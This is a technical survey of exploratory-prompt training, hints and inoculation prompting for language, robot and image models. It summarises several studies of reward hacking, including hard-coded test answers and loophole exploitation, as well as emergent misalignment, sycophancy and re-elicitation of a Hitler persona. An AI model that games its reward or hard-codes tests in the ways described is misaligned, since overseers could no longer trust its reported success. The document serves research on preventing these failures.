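Inoculation prompting also relies on a permissive training prompt, but it can start from a fixed set of flawed answers. The trainer keeps the answers unchanged and adds a request for the flaw to the prompt. This resembles relabelling, because the answers fulfil the new request, but the purpose is different. The trainer hopes the model will produce the flaw only when the prompt requests it.

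Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025) show this in *Inoculation Prompting* with mathematics answers rewritten in Spanish and in capital letters. After ordinary fine-tuning, GPT-4.1 used both Spanish and capitals on unrelated questions. When the training prompt contained "You always speak in Spanish", the model answered later questions in English but still often used capitals. When the training prompt asked for capitals instead, the model often answered in Spanish but without the capitals.

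They attribute the effect to how surprising the answers are. A request for Spanish makes Spanish likely before training starts, so the updates hardly reinforce it, just as SAGE's updates hardly reinforce a step that the hint already supplies. Inoculation is meant to produce this weak reinforcement, which is a drawback for SAGE.

Another of their experiments supports this explanation. They first trained a model to answer in Spanish whenever its prompt was "You are Bob". That prompt then worked as an inoculation against Spanish, although it does not mention the language. A similar association between "Alice" and capital letters had a weaker effect, so the mechanism is not fully reliable.

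Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues (2025) independently tested the technique on four kinds of flawed data in a second paper, *Inoculation Prompting*. In one case, they trained a 7B model on programming solutions that all hard-coded the answer to a visible test. With two of four inoculation prompts, the model wrote more correct solutions after training than before, even though the training data contained none. It could still use the hacked solutions to learn Python syntax and how to respond to a request.

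Prompts that elicited the unwanted behavior more strongly before training usually worked better as inoculations. The correlation was between 0.57 and 0.90 in four of the five cases tested. In the fifth, no prompt elicited any hacking from the untuned base model, yet some still inoculated it. Small changes in wording could have a large effect. "Behave as if the above solution is correct" reduced sycophancy, but the same sentence beginning with "Respond" was much less effective.

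A simpler mechanism accounts for part of these results. Riché and Warncke (2026), in *Conditionalization Confounds Inoculation Prompting Results*, found that a fixed but arbitrary training prompt can also keep traits from appearing elsewhere, because the model associates everything it learns with that prompt, including things the trainer wanted it to learn in general. Tests with irrelevant prompts help to separate the two mechanisms. *Inoculation Prompting Composes With Alignment Pretraining* reports such a test on emergent misalignment, in which training on a narrow fault such as insecure code makes a model give harmful answers on other subjects. Strong inoculation cut the rate of these answers from about 7% to 0.3% or less in three models, and prompts requesting the trait worked better than placebo prompts. The meaning of the request therefore matters, although the gap between training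 and test prompts explains part of the effect.

Some prompts can still elicit a behavior after inoculation. *Conditional misalignment* (2026) used training data that could lead a model to identify itself as Hitler. The inoculation prompt asked the model to answer personal questions as a well-known person from the 20th century might. After this training, no model identified itself as Hitler without a system prompt, but the rate was 90% with the inoculation prompt restored, and some paraphrases of the prompt also brought the behavior back. *Hidden-State Similarity Predicts Re-Elicitation After Inoculation Prompting* (2026) found that a prompt is more likely to bring back inoculated behavior if it puts the model into an internal state like the one it had during training. Similarity between those states predicted the behavior better than similarity between the texts, although the evidence is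 correlational and covers two behaviors in one family of models.

Suppressing a fault may also not teach the right behavior. *Why Inoculation Prompting Fails on Sycophancy* reports that when inoculation made models less likely to agree with a user's wrong answer, they rarely gave the correct one instead.

### Fixed data and fresh samples

Inoculation may work differently when the model generates its own training samples under the inoculation prompt. Wichers and colleagues studied only supervised fine-tuning, and their prompts had to describe the fault fairly exactly. Anthropic researchers found that general permission to hack was enough in on-policy reinforcement learning. The model still hacked, but the hacking no longer led to misbehavior in other areas.

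One proposed explanation is that a hack the model produces under the prompt is probably there because of the prompt. A small calculation makes the argument more exact. Let the logit of answer $a$ under the inoculation prompt be

$$\ell(a) = u(a) + s\,v(a),$$

where $u(a)$ is the model's general tendency to give the answer, $v(a)$ is 1 if the prompt asks for it and 0 if not, and $s$ is the strength of the prompt's influence. Making answer $a$ more probable pushes $s$ by $v(a) - \mathbb{E}[v]$, where the average is over the model's answers under that prompt.

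Suppose the prompt asks for hack A, and the model produces A half the time and an unrelated hack B 5% of the time. Reinforcing A pushes $s$ by $+0.5$, so part of the learning goes into following the prompt and is lost when the prompt is removed. Reinforcing B pushes $s$ by $-0.5$ and the general tendency $u(B)$ by $+0.95$, so the model learns to produce B regardless of the prompt and to follow the prompt less.

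Under on-policy sampling, A is ten times as common as B, and most updates strengthen the connection to the prompt. A fixed dataset may contain mostly B. The samples in recontextualization may also be mostly B, because the model generates them under a prompt that does not ask for A. By the same calculation, an honest answer under a prompt that asks for a hack has $v = 0$ and weakens $s$, which may explain the loss of instruction following.

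An experiment in *Countdown-Code* (2026), a testbed for reward hacking in reinforcement learning, fits this account. When an added instruction pointed to a loophole, two models exploited it in nearly 100% of attempts by the end of training. Without the instruction, they hardly ever did. This result is encouraging for inoculation but less so for methods such as SAGE, which depend on transfer from one prompt to another.

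When the fault is subtle, the prompt may have to be very specific. In later supervised experiments with more realistic hacks, a plain request to hack hardly reduced the resulting misalignment, but a variant of the long prompt that had originally generated the hacks removed it. Perhaps the long prompt described the fault better, with a worked example. But one would also expect this result if the samples still carried the request that produced them, since restoring that request would leave the model little else to learn from the fault.

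## Does the gain reach the user's own prompt?

A user who types "close the microwave" gains nothing from a robot arm that has become better at "push on the microwave door until it shuts" unless the improvement carries over to the user's prompt. This is the first point on which the views differ. If an exploratory success is good training material for the user's prompt as it stands, updating that prompt alone should be enough. If each rollout should train the prompt that produced it, the trainer can leave the user's prompt out of the update and rely on transfer. In the robot work that the microwave example comes from, Jiang and colleagues tried both approaches and settled on updating the two prompts together.

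### Finding instructions that work

Prompt Driven Exploration (PDE) starts with a robot model that fails. When told to "put the green container on the bottom rack", the arm picks up the container but does not get it fully onto the rack. A vision-language model, which takes in images as well as text, examines the failed attempt and rewrites the instruction. Adding the word "completely" was enough to make the arm finish the job, with no change to the robot model's weights.

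In the simulated experiments, this search runs for ten rounds before training. In each round, the vision-language model proposes five instructions per task, and the arm tries each one ten times. The model then uses the success rates and one-sentence summaries of what the arm did to propose the next round's instructions. Any instruction that succeeds at least once joins a pool. The search used 0.4% of the simulation steps, and on the hardest tasks it raised the untrained policy's success rate from 1.3% to 6.4%.

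During training, each rollout uses either the user's prompt or an instruction from the pool. The share that uses the user's prompt is

$$\alpha = \mathrm{clip}\!\left(\frac{\bar s}{0.5},\ 0.05,\ 1\right),$$

where $\bar s$ is a running average of the success rate under that prompt. While the user's prompt almost never works, 95% of the rollouts come from the pool. At a success rate of 20% the user's prompt supplies 40% of them, and at 50% it supplies them all. From then on the robot is doing ordinary reinforcement learning, so a high final score under the user's prompt need not have come from the exploratory rollouts directly.

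### The square-root ratio

For the update, Jiang and colleagues use proximal policy optimization (PPO), the older algorithm from which GRPO takes its clipped ratio. They average the action's log-probabilities under the two prompts, which puts a geometric mean in the numerator (camera images omitted):

$$r_t = \frac{\sqrt{\pi_\theta(a_t \mid x)\,\pi_\theta(a_t \mid z)}}{\pi_{\text{old}}(a_t \mid z)}.$$

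The gradient of $\log r_t$ is then half the gradient under $x$ plus half the gradient under $z$. An arithmetic mean would split the credit in proportion to the two probabilities. For an action with a probability of 1% under the user's prompt and 50% under the exploratory one, the user's prompt would get 2% of the credit.

Before the first step, $r_t$ equals $\sqrt{p/q}$, the square root of the action's importance weight. Its mean over samples from $q$ is the Bhattacharyya coefficient $B = \sum_a \sqrt{p(a)\,q(a)}$, which measures the overlap between $p$ and $q$. Its second moment is $\mathbb{E}_q[p/q] = 1$, as long as $q$ covers $p$. The variance is therefore $1 - B^2$, which cannot exceed 1, whereas the variance of the full weight has no upper limit. Taking the square root reduces a weight of 90 to about 9.5. Jiang and colleagues point out that the bound applies only to this multiplier at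 the start of an update, not to the variance of the whole gradient.

The price is bias. The geometric mean of two distributions does not sum to one, so the update is an unbiased estimate of neither prompt's gradient. The case with success rates of 1% and 50% gives an idea of the size, assuming a baseline of 0.5 and a separate logit for each prompt:

| Update | Push on success under the user's prompt | Push on success under the exploratory prompt |
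|---|---|---|
| User's prompt, full importance weights | 0.0099 | 0 |
| Both prompts, square-root ratio | 0.019 | 0.097 |
| User's prompt, uncorrected | 0.25 | 0 |
| Exploratory prompt only | 0 | 0.25 |

The square-root ratio pushes the user's prompt about twice as hard as the true gradient would, and a thirteenth as hard as the uncorrected update does. Most of its effect still falls on the exploratory prompt. If the same holds in a real robot model, the method depends more on transfer from the exploratory prompt to the user's than the even split of the gradient suggests.

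### Updating one prompt or both

Jiang and colleagues compared the options on ten simulated tasks, altered versions of ones the robot model already knew. They report training success, which is success under whatever prompts a run was using at the time, and for two of the runs they also report success under the user's prompt:

| Training run | Training success | Success under the user's prompt |
|---|---|---|
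| Full pool, both prompts updated | 59.6% | 63.8% |
| Full pool, only the user's prompt updated | 49.6% | Not reported |
| Full pool, only the exploratory prompt updated | 45.0% | Not reported |
| Single best exploratory prompt | 65.4% | 39.6% |

Updating both prompts raised training success ten points above updating the user's prompt alone, but training success is the wrong measure for comparing the views. The run with the highest training success, shown in the last row, did far worse than the full method when tested on the user's prompt. The order of the 49.6% and 45.0% runs could also reverse on that test.

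The differences are also small given that there are only ten tasks, since solving one more can raise the average by up to ten points. Jiang and colleagues treat a spread from 58.8% to 63.7% among three settings of the sampling schedule as within the standard error. They also don't specify whether the run that updated only the user's prompt kept the exploratory prompt in the ratio's denominator. The 49.6% is the result for a version of importance weighting if it did, or for the uncorrected update if the user's prompt was in both the numerator and the denominator.

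### Results under the user's prompt

Tests with the user's prompt alone are more informative. Jiang and colleagues compared PDE with PPO and ordinary action noise on three robot models in LIBERO-PRO, a simulated benchmark of manipulation tasks. The hard tasks are those on which the model never or almost never succeeded before training.

| Robot model | Prompts updated | Hard tasks, action noise | Hard tasks, PDE | All tasks, action noise | All tasks, PDE |
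|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $\pi_{0.5}$ | Both | 13.3% | 19.5% | 58.4% | 63.3% |
| $\pi_0$ | Both | 12.2% | 12.7% | 47.6% | 50.8% |
| GR00T | The one that produced the rollout | 12.7% | 20.3% | 59.7% | 65.3% |

GR00T's update never applied an exploratory success to the user's prompt, yet GR00T gained as much as $\pi_{0.5}$. On five of its 49 hard tasks, training with action noise ended at 0% success, while PDE ended between 80% and 100%. The user's prompt had produced no success on these tasks before training, so its first successes probably came by transfer. That transfer may have been from a different task, however, because each policy trains on ten tasks at once.

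PDE also did worse than action noise on some hard tasks, despite its higher average. On two other hard tasks, GR00T reached 92% and 56% with action noise and 0% with PDE. With $\pi_0$, action noise reached 100% on two hard tasks where PDE reached 0%. A policy usually either learns such a task or doesn't, and the outcome seems to depend largely on chance. PDE's average gain of seven or eight points on the hard tasks therefore reflects only slightly more wins than losses.

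A real robot arm succeeded in 9 of 60 test attempts (15%) before training, 12 (20%) after PPO with action noise and 27 (45%) after PPO with PDE. The tests covered three tasks with 20 attempts each, and training used 128 attempts per task. PDE improved the success rate on all three tasks, while action noise slightly lowered it on one. PDE's advantage is too large to be due to chance in the test attempts, although another training run might have turned out differently.

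Varied wording explains little of this gain. Jiang and colleagues replaced the pool with five random paraphrases per task, written without feedback from the robot. They describe the result as similar to action noise in the main text, but as somewhat above action noise and below PDE in the appendix. Before training, the paraphrases succeeded in 6.8% of attempts on average, compared with 29.2% for the instructions found by the search. The paraphrases never succeeded on nine of the ten tasks, which left the trainer little to transfer on those tasks.

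The average KL divergence between the two prompted policies fell from 1.21 to 0.34 over 120 steps. This is also consistent with transfer, but the update pushes both prompts towards the same successful actions, so one would expect some convergence even without transfer. The average may also include rollouts from the user's own prompt, which have zero divergence by definition and would pull the average down as they become more common during training. A comparison with the exploratory-only run would have been more informative.

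For the microwave, at least, the skill carried over to prompts not used in training. After PDE, the arm succeeded in 95.2% of attempts with five new paraphrases, compared with 10.4% after training with action noise.

### Code and mathematics

PDE's advantage did not last when Jiang and colleagues tried it on language models. On LiveCodeBench, a set of programming problems, the model rewrote its own prompts after looking at its attempts but not their scores. The baseline was plain RLOO, which compares each rollout with the mean reward of the others in its group. On held-out problems with the ordinary prompt, accuracy after the first batch was 42.4% with PDE and 29.9% without it. After the fourth batch, it was 54.6% with PDE and 41.3% without it. The two methods were level at about the eighth batch, and plain RLOO finished ahead.

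On AIME 2026, PDE scored 48.9% and GRPO scored 45.8% after the first of three rounds, and both ended at 53.3%. The model trained on the same 30 problems it was tested on, so this is a fair test of transfer from one prompt to another on the same problem, but it doesn't show whether the model became better at mathematics.

These models could already solve many of the problems without a new prompt. In that case, exploration saves time at the start, but ordinary training catches up. The arms that benefited most, by contrast, had no successes to learn from. The AIME run also used the arithmetic mean that Jiang and colleagues had rejected for the robots, so the user's prompt got almost no credit for a step that only the exploratory prompt made likely.

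### Hints that stay too long

To first order, how much a gain on one prompt transfers to another depends on the angle between their gradients. Wang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Teach to Learn*, measured this angle in an 8-billion-parameter language model that attempts mathematics problems without hints and, when every attempt fails, tries again with hints. During the first 50 training steps, the gradients with and without hints were often nearly at right angles. A step that improved answers with hints would then do almost nothing, to first order, for answers without them.

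I would not take the angle as proof. Gradients from small batches are noisy enough that two estimates of the same gradient can also look unrelated. If a tenth of each estimate's squared length were shared signal and the rest independent noise, the angle between them would be about 84 degrees. The two gradients also came from different problems, because only problems the model had failed received hints. The natural control is the angle between the gradients from two batches of plain attempts.

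The accuracy results are better evidence. Training with several hints per failed problem made the model improve faster at first, but its accuracy without hints later declined. When it trained with one hint per problem, that accuracy kept rising slowly. *Teach to Learn* attributes the decline to hinted attempts dominating the update. Problems that the model fails without help still produce both successes and failures when it has hints, so their influence on the update does not fade by itself.

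The proposed remedy, hint annealing, multiplies the hinted advantages by a weight

$$\beta = \mathrm{clip}(\kappa\,u^{\gamma},\ 0,\ 1), \qquad u = \frac{\text{share of problems with no success}}{\text{share with no success} + \text{share with mixed results}},$$

where both shares refer to plain attempts and are running averages. With $\gamma = 5$, the best of the values tested, and $\kappa = 1$ for illustration, the weight is 0.24 when unsolved problems outnumber mixed ones by three to one, and 0.03 when the two are equally common.

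| Training of the 8B model | Average accuracy without hints |
|---|---|
| None | 38.02% |
| GRPO without hints | 47.58% |
| Hints at a fixed weight | 44.96% |
| Hints with a linear decay | 48.25% |
| Hints annealed by $\beta$ | 53.76% |

Hints at a fixed weight performed worse than no hints. The hinted runs in the table also trained the model to write the hints, which may account for part of the gap, but the decay schedule alone adds almost nine points. PDE's sampling schedule has a similar effect, shifting rollouts back to the user's prompt. When Jiang and colleagues kept the sampling shares fixed, training success was lower, though still higher than with action noise.

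### Behavior that stays with its prompt

If a model trained on exploratory prompts ties what it learns to those prompts, the gain does not transfer to the user's own prompt. Riché and Warncke found models tying what they learned to the training prompt in their inoculation experiments, and they call this effect conditionalization.

In one experiment, a model learned to answer in French and in capital letters from training prompts that all contained the same request for capitals. Without that request, the model stopped using capitals, as intended, but it also lost nearly all its French, which the request had never mentioned. Training with thousands of rewordings of the request instead of one brought back the French but not the capitals. In most of the other experiments, rewording also brought back the unwanted behavior. For a model trained on bad medical advice, one irrelevant prompt, a chess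 player's persona, partly prevented misbehavior on other subjects. In an experiment with Spanish and capitals, however, irrelevant prompts made both traits spread more.

Riché and Warncke used supervised fine-tuning with a single training run per condition, and answering in French is a stylistic habit rather than a skill. Still, their results suggest a plausible explanation for why the robot trained on one exploratory prompt fell from 65.4% to 39.6% when it got the user's prompt. Its skill may have become tied to the training prompt, which varied prompts should make less likely. Some of the gain probably still transferred, because random paraphrases had succeeded in only 6.8% of attempts on those tasks before training, and the user's prompt had probably started well below 39.6%. The full method both varied the prompts and returned to the user's prompt, so the comparison can't show how much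 each contributed to its better result.

### Help that transfers less

Changing how a model uses a hint in training can raise its success with the hint and lower its success without it. In *POPE*, Qu, Setlur and colleagues (2026) gave a model the opening of a human solution to each hard problem and told it to continue from there. Half the training data included this opening and half did not. When they changed only the instruction, telling the model not to repeat, paraphrase or refer to the opening, it solved more problems with the opening and fewer without it, measured by success in at least one of 32 attempts.

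The proposed explanation is that a model that restates the given opening steps also practises getting from the problem to those steps. Since it has learned to finish from there, it only needs to reach a similar point by itself. A model that continues from the steps without restating them never practises reaching them. The written solutions are consistent with this explanation. After training with the original instruction, the model's unaided answers reused ideas from the opening steps, but after training with the changed instruction, they mostly did not.

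*Learning to Hint for Reinforcement Learning* tries to measure the problem in advance. Its method, HiLL, trains a second model to write hints, and defines a hint's reliance $\rho$ as the average, over correct hinted answers, of the log-probability with the hint minus the log-probability without it. If $p_S$ and $q_S$ are the distributions over correct answers without and with the hint, then

$$\rho = \log\frac{J_q}{J_p} + \mathrm{KL}(q_S\,\|\,p_S), \qquad\text{so}\qquad J_p \ge J_q\,e^{-\rho}.$$

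This inequality does not guarantee transfer, although the paper presents it that way, because both success rates are those of the model before the update. If the model succeeds 1% of the time without the hint and 50% with it, $\rho$ is at least $\log 50 \approx 3.9$, and the inequality implies at most the 1% we already knew. It does not determine how far training on the hinted answers will raise that rate.

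Low reliance does seem to work as a rule of thumb, though. Adding a reward for low reliance, measured per token, to the hint writer's reward for mixed results raised average accuracy without hints from 23.7% to 24.6% on a 3B model and from 42.7% to 44.2% on a 7B model. The hints also became shorter and vaguer. For one geometry problem, the hint had 18 words and suggested introducing a parameter and then eliminating it, and the model succeeded in 13% of its attempts. Without the reward for low reliance, the hint had 108 words and set up the equations, and the model succeeded in 38% of its attempts.

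### Separating transfer from extra practice

Most of these experiments keep some training on the user's own prompt, so any gain has two possible explanations. Skill learned under the exploratory prompt may transfer, or the exploratory rollouts may supply more successes to learn from, improving the model in general ways until ordinary training on the user's prompt can work on its own. These explanations are hard to tell apart. For example, on one of the robot's tasks, PDE had no success at the start or after 30 steps but reached 81.8% after 120. Jiang and colleagues acknowledge that the first success could have come from practice on other tasks or from a lucky attempt later in training.

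In *Reuse your FLOPs*, Setlur, Wang and colleagues (2026) come closest to isolating transfer. They appended the opening of a correct solution to each problem and, in one set of experiments, trained only on problems with these openings. The model improved first with openings of about the length it had trained on, then with shorter ones, and eventually on the bare problem. When trained only with very long openings, it took about 800 steps to show a measurable gain on the bare problem.

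The model did more than memorize the openings. For one problem, more than half of the openings mentioned the Erdős–Gallai theorem, and at first about 90% of the model's continuations used it. Training made that approach less common and made one based on a theorem of Dirichlet, which had appeared in fewer than 2% of continuations, more common. The model's answers changed in the same way when it was given the problem without an opening, a prompt it had never trained on.

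Another of their experiments provides a partial control. They trained the model on one hard problem with a second problem and its solution in the prompt. A test counted as a success if any of four attempts was right. When the two problems required the same strategy, the model solved the first in 63% of tests and the second, by itself, in 60%. After training on the first problem alone, it solved that problem in 18% of tests. When the two problems were unrelated, the extra material made little difference, so the gain evidently depends on relevant content and not just a longer prompt.

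A decisive experiment would start from tasks on which the user's prompt never succeeds and exploratory prompts sometimes do. Copies of one model would then train in different ways, with no rollouts from the user's prompt in any of them:

- The first copy updates only the exploratory prompts for these tasks.
- The second does the same for other tasks of the same kind, with equally many groups of mixed results and updates of the same average size.
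- The remaining copies learn from the first copy's rollouts but update the user's prompt, one with importance weights and one without.

The trainer would test every copy at intervals on the original tasks, under the user's prompt. Any gain in the second copy would come from extra practice, and the first copy's lead over it would be transfer from the changed request to the user's. The other copies would show what direct credit adds and whether correcting it helps. SAGE's runs with only hinted questions and PromptRL's runs with no original prompts resemble the first copy, but neither paper had a counterpart to the second. Xu and colleagues had something like that control when they shuffled relabelled instructions among the robot's rollouts, but their robot kept training with the user's request.

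In a last stage, each copy would get the same budget of ordinary training on the user's prompt. Even a rise from zero to 3% could matter, since it would give GRPO its first mixed groups. The LiveCodeBench result is a reason to run this stage until the curves level off, because the leader after four batches was not the final winner.

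## Can the reward tell when the exploratory prompt asks for something else?

Training on samples from an exploratory prompt may improve the model's responses to the user's prompt but also teach it to add things the user didn't request. Suppose a user asks an image model for "a blue bench and a white cat", and the trainer generates pictures from "a blue bench and a white cat at sunset". The reward depends only on the objects and their colours, so a sunset doesn't affect the score. Training the model directly on these pictures as responses to the user's prompt is safe only if the reward covers everything the user cares about. The other views differ on how to handle what the reward leaves out.

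### One sunset under two standards

Suppose each prompt produces a correct picture half the time. Sunsets appear in 10% of pictures under the user's prompt and 90% under the exploratory one, whether or not the picture is correct. Each kind of picture has its own logit, and the baseline is the mean reward. The table gives the expected push under the user's prompt, first when the scorer judges each picture by the user's prompt and then when it also requires a sunset.

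| Standard for the reward | Update | Correct, with sunset | Correct, without sunset | All sunset pictures, correct or not |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| User's prompt | Full importance weights | +0.025 | +0.225 | 0 |
| User's prompt | Uncorrected | +0.225 | +0.025 | 0 |
| Exploratory prompt | Full importance weights | +0.048 | −0.023 | +0.045 |
| Exploratory prompt | Uncorrected | +0.248 | −0.023 | +0.045 |

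Under the user's standard, the weighted update mostly reinforces the daylight pictures that the user's prompt already produces, while the uncorrected update mostly reinforces sunsets. If the trainer keeps sampling from the same exploratory distribution, half the correct pictures under the user's prompt show a sunset once the learning rate times the number of steps reaches about 11, and 90% do at about 22.

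The last column shows what happens if the model can only make sunsets more or less common in all its pictures at once. The pushes then cancel under the user's standard, as they do for any habit unrelated to success. A real network probably falls in between. Imitating the correct exploratory pictures without a baseline trains the model toward a sunset share of 90% in both cases.

If each picture trains the model's response to the prompt that produced it, the response to the user's prompt changes only through shared weights, and the model can learn to paint sunsets when someone asks for them. But if relabelling adds every visible sunset to the captions, only the daylight pictures keep the user's wording, and the model could learn never to show a sunset for that request.

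Scoring pictures against the exploratory prompt causes a different error. A correct daylight picture, which is what the user asked for, now counts as a failure, and both updates make it less likely. Importance weights cannot correct this, as noted under covariate shift. With enough training, the weighted update also leads the model to produce sunsets every time.

To first order, the uncorrected update still raises the share of pictures that satisfy the user, but half as fast as it would with the right standard. A trainer who tracked only that share would see slow progress but no sign of the damage.

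### How far each change moves the request

Adding noise to a picture's internal representation doesn't change the request, but it can change what the finished model draws. Li and colleagues compared their learned noise with Flow-GRPO's uniform noise. Learned noise raised the score on GenEval2, a test of whether pictures contain what the prompt specifies, from 0.496 to 0.566 over three training seeds. In 86.1% of judgments, annotators found that learned noise had changed the content and composition of scenes more than uniform noise had, relative to the untrained model. They preferred its pictures overall, so the changes were not necessarily bad. Since this comparison involved no exploratory prompt, new content under the user's prompt does not by itself show that an exploratory prompt has carried over.

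A paraphrase is meant to change the words but keep the meaning. *PromptSMC* (Lian, Zhao and Schön, 2026) varied only the wording, keeping even the starting noise fixed, and the pictures still differed noticeably on all three image models tested. A request leaves most of a picture unspecified, and the wording evidently influences how the model fills in the rest.

Their method uses this effect without any training. It generates several pictures at once, copies the most promising ones partway through, and has a language model reword the prompts of the copies so that they develop differently. The reward always compares a picture with the user's original prompt. On 120 prompts from GenEval, they compared instructions for the rewriter:

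| Instruction | Average words per prompt | GenEval score |
|---|---|---|
| No rewriting | 8.0 | 0.727 |
| Rephrase without adding details | 10.0 | 0.731 |
| Keep objects, counts, colours and positions; vary wording and photographic presentation | 21.4 | 0.788 |
| Make the prompt more detailed | 45.5 | 0.758 |

The best instruction tells the rewriter to preserve exactly the properties GenEval checks. It also forbids new objects, attributes and settings, but the prompts still grew from 8 words to 21, so the rewriter added something. If it added lighting or camera angle, GenEval would not detect the change. Plain rephrasing was safer but did little, partly because 68% of the resulting prompts were duplicates. With so few prompts, the gap between the last two rows could be due to chance.

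Changing the emphasis keeps the user's words but can upset the balance between them. When Chae and colleagues give a word extra weight, they move its embedding up to 20% further from that of an empty prompt. The extra weight cannot add a sunset, but on "bench" it might produce a picture with a large bench and a cat that is hard to find. Lowering the guidance early, while the composition is forming, weakens the whole request and leaves more of the scene to the model's own tendencies.

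With both changes, training needed about 20% fewer samples to reach the same reward, measured with exploration switched off. Chae and colleagues also stop exploring after three quarters of training, so the model gets some practice with the ordinary settings in the last quarter.

It is harder to tell whether a perturbed embedding still matches the user's request, because nobody can read an embedding as text. Random noise is not especially likely to add a sunset. But Hu and colleagues learn the perturbations in their method, *E²PO*, and according to a published summary, the aim is to keep the pictures in a group distinguishable. A perturbation could do that by adding a sunset to some of them. The summary reports that GenEval rose from 0.917 to 0.932 on Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium and that diversity increased, but we can't tell from a GenEval score whether the extra diversity stays within what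 users would want.

Hints depart further from the user's request, and new instructions depart furthest. But the reward can still check whether the door is shut after an instruction such as "push on the microwave door". When the prompt contains a hint, by contrast, a final answer gets the same score whether the model worked it out or took it from the hint.

### Hints that reveal and hints that suggest

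*HINT* (Wang, Han and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes answer-level hints, which reveal part of a solution, from heuristic hints, which suggest an idea. In its method, a 72-billion-parameter model is given the question and its final answer and writes a one-sentence hint, ideally under 20 words, that must not reveal any of the answer. The model being trained gets this hint only after all its attempts at the question have failed.

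To show the danger of answer-level hints, they trained a 7B model that received part of a solution after each complete failure. Its training reward rose quickly while its accuracy on unhinted test problems stagnated. The rewarded answers were correct, but the checker gave the same reward of 1 whether the model had found the solution itself or finished one it had been given.

Answer-level hints also seem to have made the model's next-token choices less varied on questions that needed no hint. Average entropy, a measure of this variety, was 0.141 on those questions with an existing answer-level method, compared with 0.198 with heuristic hints and 0.203 with plain GRPO. A reward for correct answers does not measure this loss of variety either.

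Wang and colleagues propose a measure called Affinity to track how usable guided rollouts are:

$$\text{Affinity} = E \cdot e^{-U/\tau}, \qquad \tau = \delta/2.$$

$E$ is the share of the total absolute advantage that falls on tokens whose log-probability ratio is within $\delta$ of zero, and $U$ is the weighted standard deviation of the ratios within that range. If $\delta = 0.2$, $E = 0.8$ and $U = 0.05$, Affinity is about 0.49. Affinity is low when clipping would remove much of the signal or when the remaining ratios vary widely.

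Affinity measures how smoothly training can use a rollout, not whether the rollout answers the user's request. A sunset picture and a daylight picture with the same ratios and advantages would get the same Affinity. If the numerator and denominator of the ratio use the same prompt, every ratio starts at one and Affinity starts at its maximum, however improbable the answer would be without the hint.

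Wang and colleagues do not make clear which ratio they used. They state that the update uses only the original question, so that the model does not learn to rely on hints, but their formula keeps the hint in both parts of the ratio. Taking the gradient on the original question teaches the model to produce, without the hint, any step that the hint supplied.

On the 7B model, GRPO averaged 40.0 on four mathematics benchmarks and 58.2 on three more general benchmarks. Heuristic hints raised these averages to 41.9 and 59.7. Two methods with answer-level hints scored 40.2 and 38.5 on mathematics, and both scored below GRPO on the general benchmarks.

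One of their examples shows how hard it is to credit a hint. The problem is to find $a + b$, where $a$ and $b$ are positive integers and exactly 2009 positive integers, including 1776, cannot be written as $ma + nb$ with nonnegative integers $m$ and $n$. The hint is a question about how many integers cannot be written that way, but the failed attempt had already used the formula for that number. It failed because it chose 42 and 99, which share a factor of 3. The next attempt reached the correct sum, 133, perhaps only because it was another attempt. It also mislabelled its candidates for $a$ and $b$ as values of $a-1$ and $b-1$, an error that a check of the final answer would miss.

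### Keeping hinted successes from taking over

*ADHint* (Zhang, Tan and colleagues, 2025) uses the opening of a stronger model's solution as the hint and treats it as part of the answer. The update can therefore teach the model to write the opening on its own, although *ADHint* leaves the opening out of the update when the attempt fails.

Pooling hinted and unhinted attempts in one group favors the prompt that succeeds more often. In one reported run with pooled groups, the reward for hinted attempts kept rising while the reward for unhinted attempts collapsed. A trainer who looked only at the hinted reward would have concluded that the model was improving.

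Their remedy is to rescale the pooled advantages. Let $m$ be the mean reward of all attempts at a problem and $m_k$ the mean for attempts of the same kind, hinted or unhinted. A positive advantage is multiplied by $m/m_k$ and a negative one by $m_k/m$. Suppose there are equally many attempts of each kind, and 25% of the unhinted and 75% of the hinted ones succeed:

| Attempt | Pooled advantage | Rescaled advantage |
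|---|---|---|
| Unhinted success | +1 | +2 |
| Unhinted failure | −1 | −0.5 |
| Hinted success | +1 | +0.67 |
| Hinted failure | −1 | −1.5 |

Before rescaling, the advantages average −0.5 for unhinted attempts and +0.5 for hinted ones. After rescaling, both average +0.125. The two averages match exactly only because the success rates in this example are symmetric, but rescaling also helps when every unhinted attempt fails. The rescaling factor for those failures is then zero, so the hinted successes no longer cause the update to penalize them.

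On a 7B model that answers questions about images, the full method averaged 58.6 on six benchmarks without hints, compared with 56.5 for GRPO. The same method with ordinary pooled advantages scored 57.7. A model that had lost the ability to work without hints would be unlikely to score that high, unless the score came from a checkpoint before the collapse. This model did best with short openings, at most 20% of the stronger model's solution.

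### Correct answers with a missing beginning

Rebalancing does not reveal whether a hinted success contains reasoning the model could repeat without the hint. For example, a model might be asked to find the largest root of $x^3 - 6x^2 - 13x + 42$, with the hint that 7 is a root. It writes that dividing by $x - 7$ leaves $x^2 + x - 6$, whose roots are 2 and −3, so the largest root is 7. The answer and every step are correct, so a grader who checked the solution line by line would find no error.

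But the solution doesn't show where $x - 7$ came from, and finding a first root is the hard part of the problem without the hint. Training the bare question on this solution makes the model more likely to begin by dividing by $x - 7$, which helps with this cubic but gives no method for the next one. The model may learn to start confidently from an unjustified number.

If the hint were to try the divisors of 42, the model would instead test 1, 2, 3 and so on, and this search would appear in the solution, where training could reinforce it. Both solutions get a reward of 1. HiLL scores its hints by how much a solution's probability drops when the trainer removes the hint. That drop would probably distinguish the two solutions, because the opening of the first is very unlikely without the hint.

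*Rationale-Guided Policy Optimization* (RGPO; Phan, Hegde and colleagues, 2026) uses the reward to filter answers that the model produced with help. The model first attempts each problem without help. If it failed the problem on the previous pass through the data, it also attempts it with the first part of a reference solution as a guide. The trainer accepts a guided answer only if its reward is higher than that of every unguided answer to the same problem. It then trains the model to produce the accepted answer from the original prompt, with a small weight and alongside ordinary reinforcement learning.

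The gate was tested in a simulation where each problem requires four difficult decisions. The reference solutions were wrong about three of the eight types of decision.

| Training | Accuracy on new hard problems without hints |
|---|---|
| GRPO | 0.0% |
| Supervised learning on the faulty references | 12.8% |
| RGPO | 99.5% |
| Full reference always visible | About 1%, the level of chance |

Without the gate, RGPO did about as badly as training on the references themselves. With it, an average of 7.4 accepted answers per run was enough to start learning. The gate worked because it could reject guided attempts that ended in a wrong answer. The cubic solution would pass the gate because its answer is right and its weakness does not affect the score.

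The gate also misses small errors. In one accepted answer, about the number of edges on a box with its corners cut off, the model reached the correct total of 36 but described the box's six faces as two pairs of identical faces instead of three. The guided prompt had also included the model's earlier answer of 24 and a score showing that it was wrong, which no user would provide.

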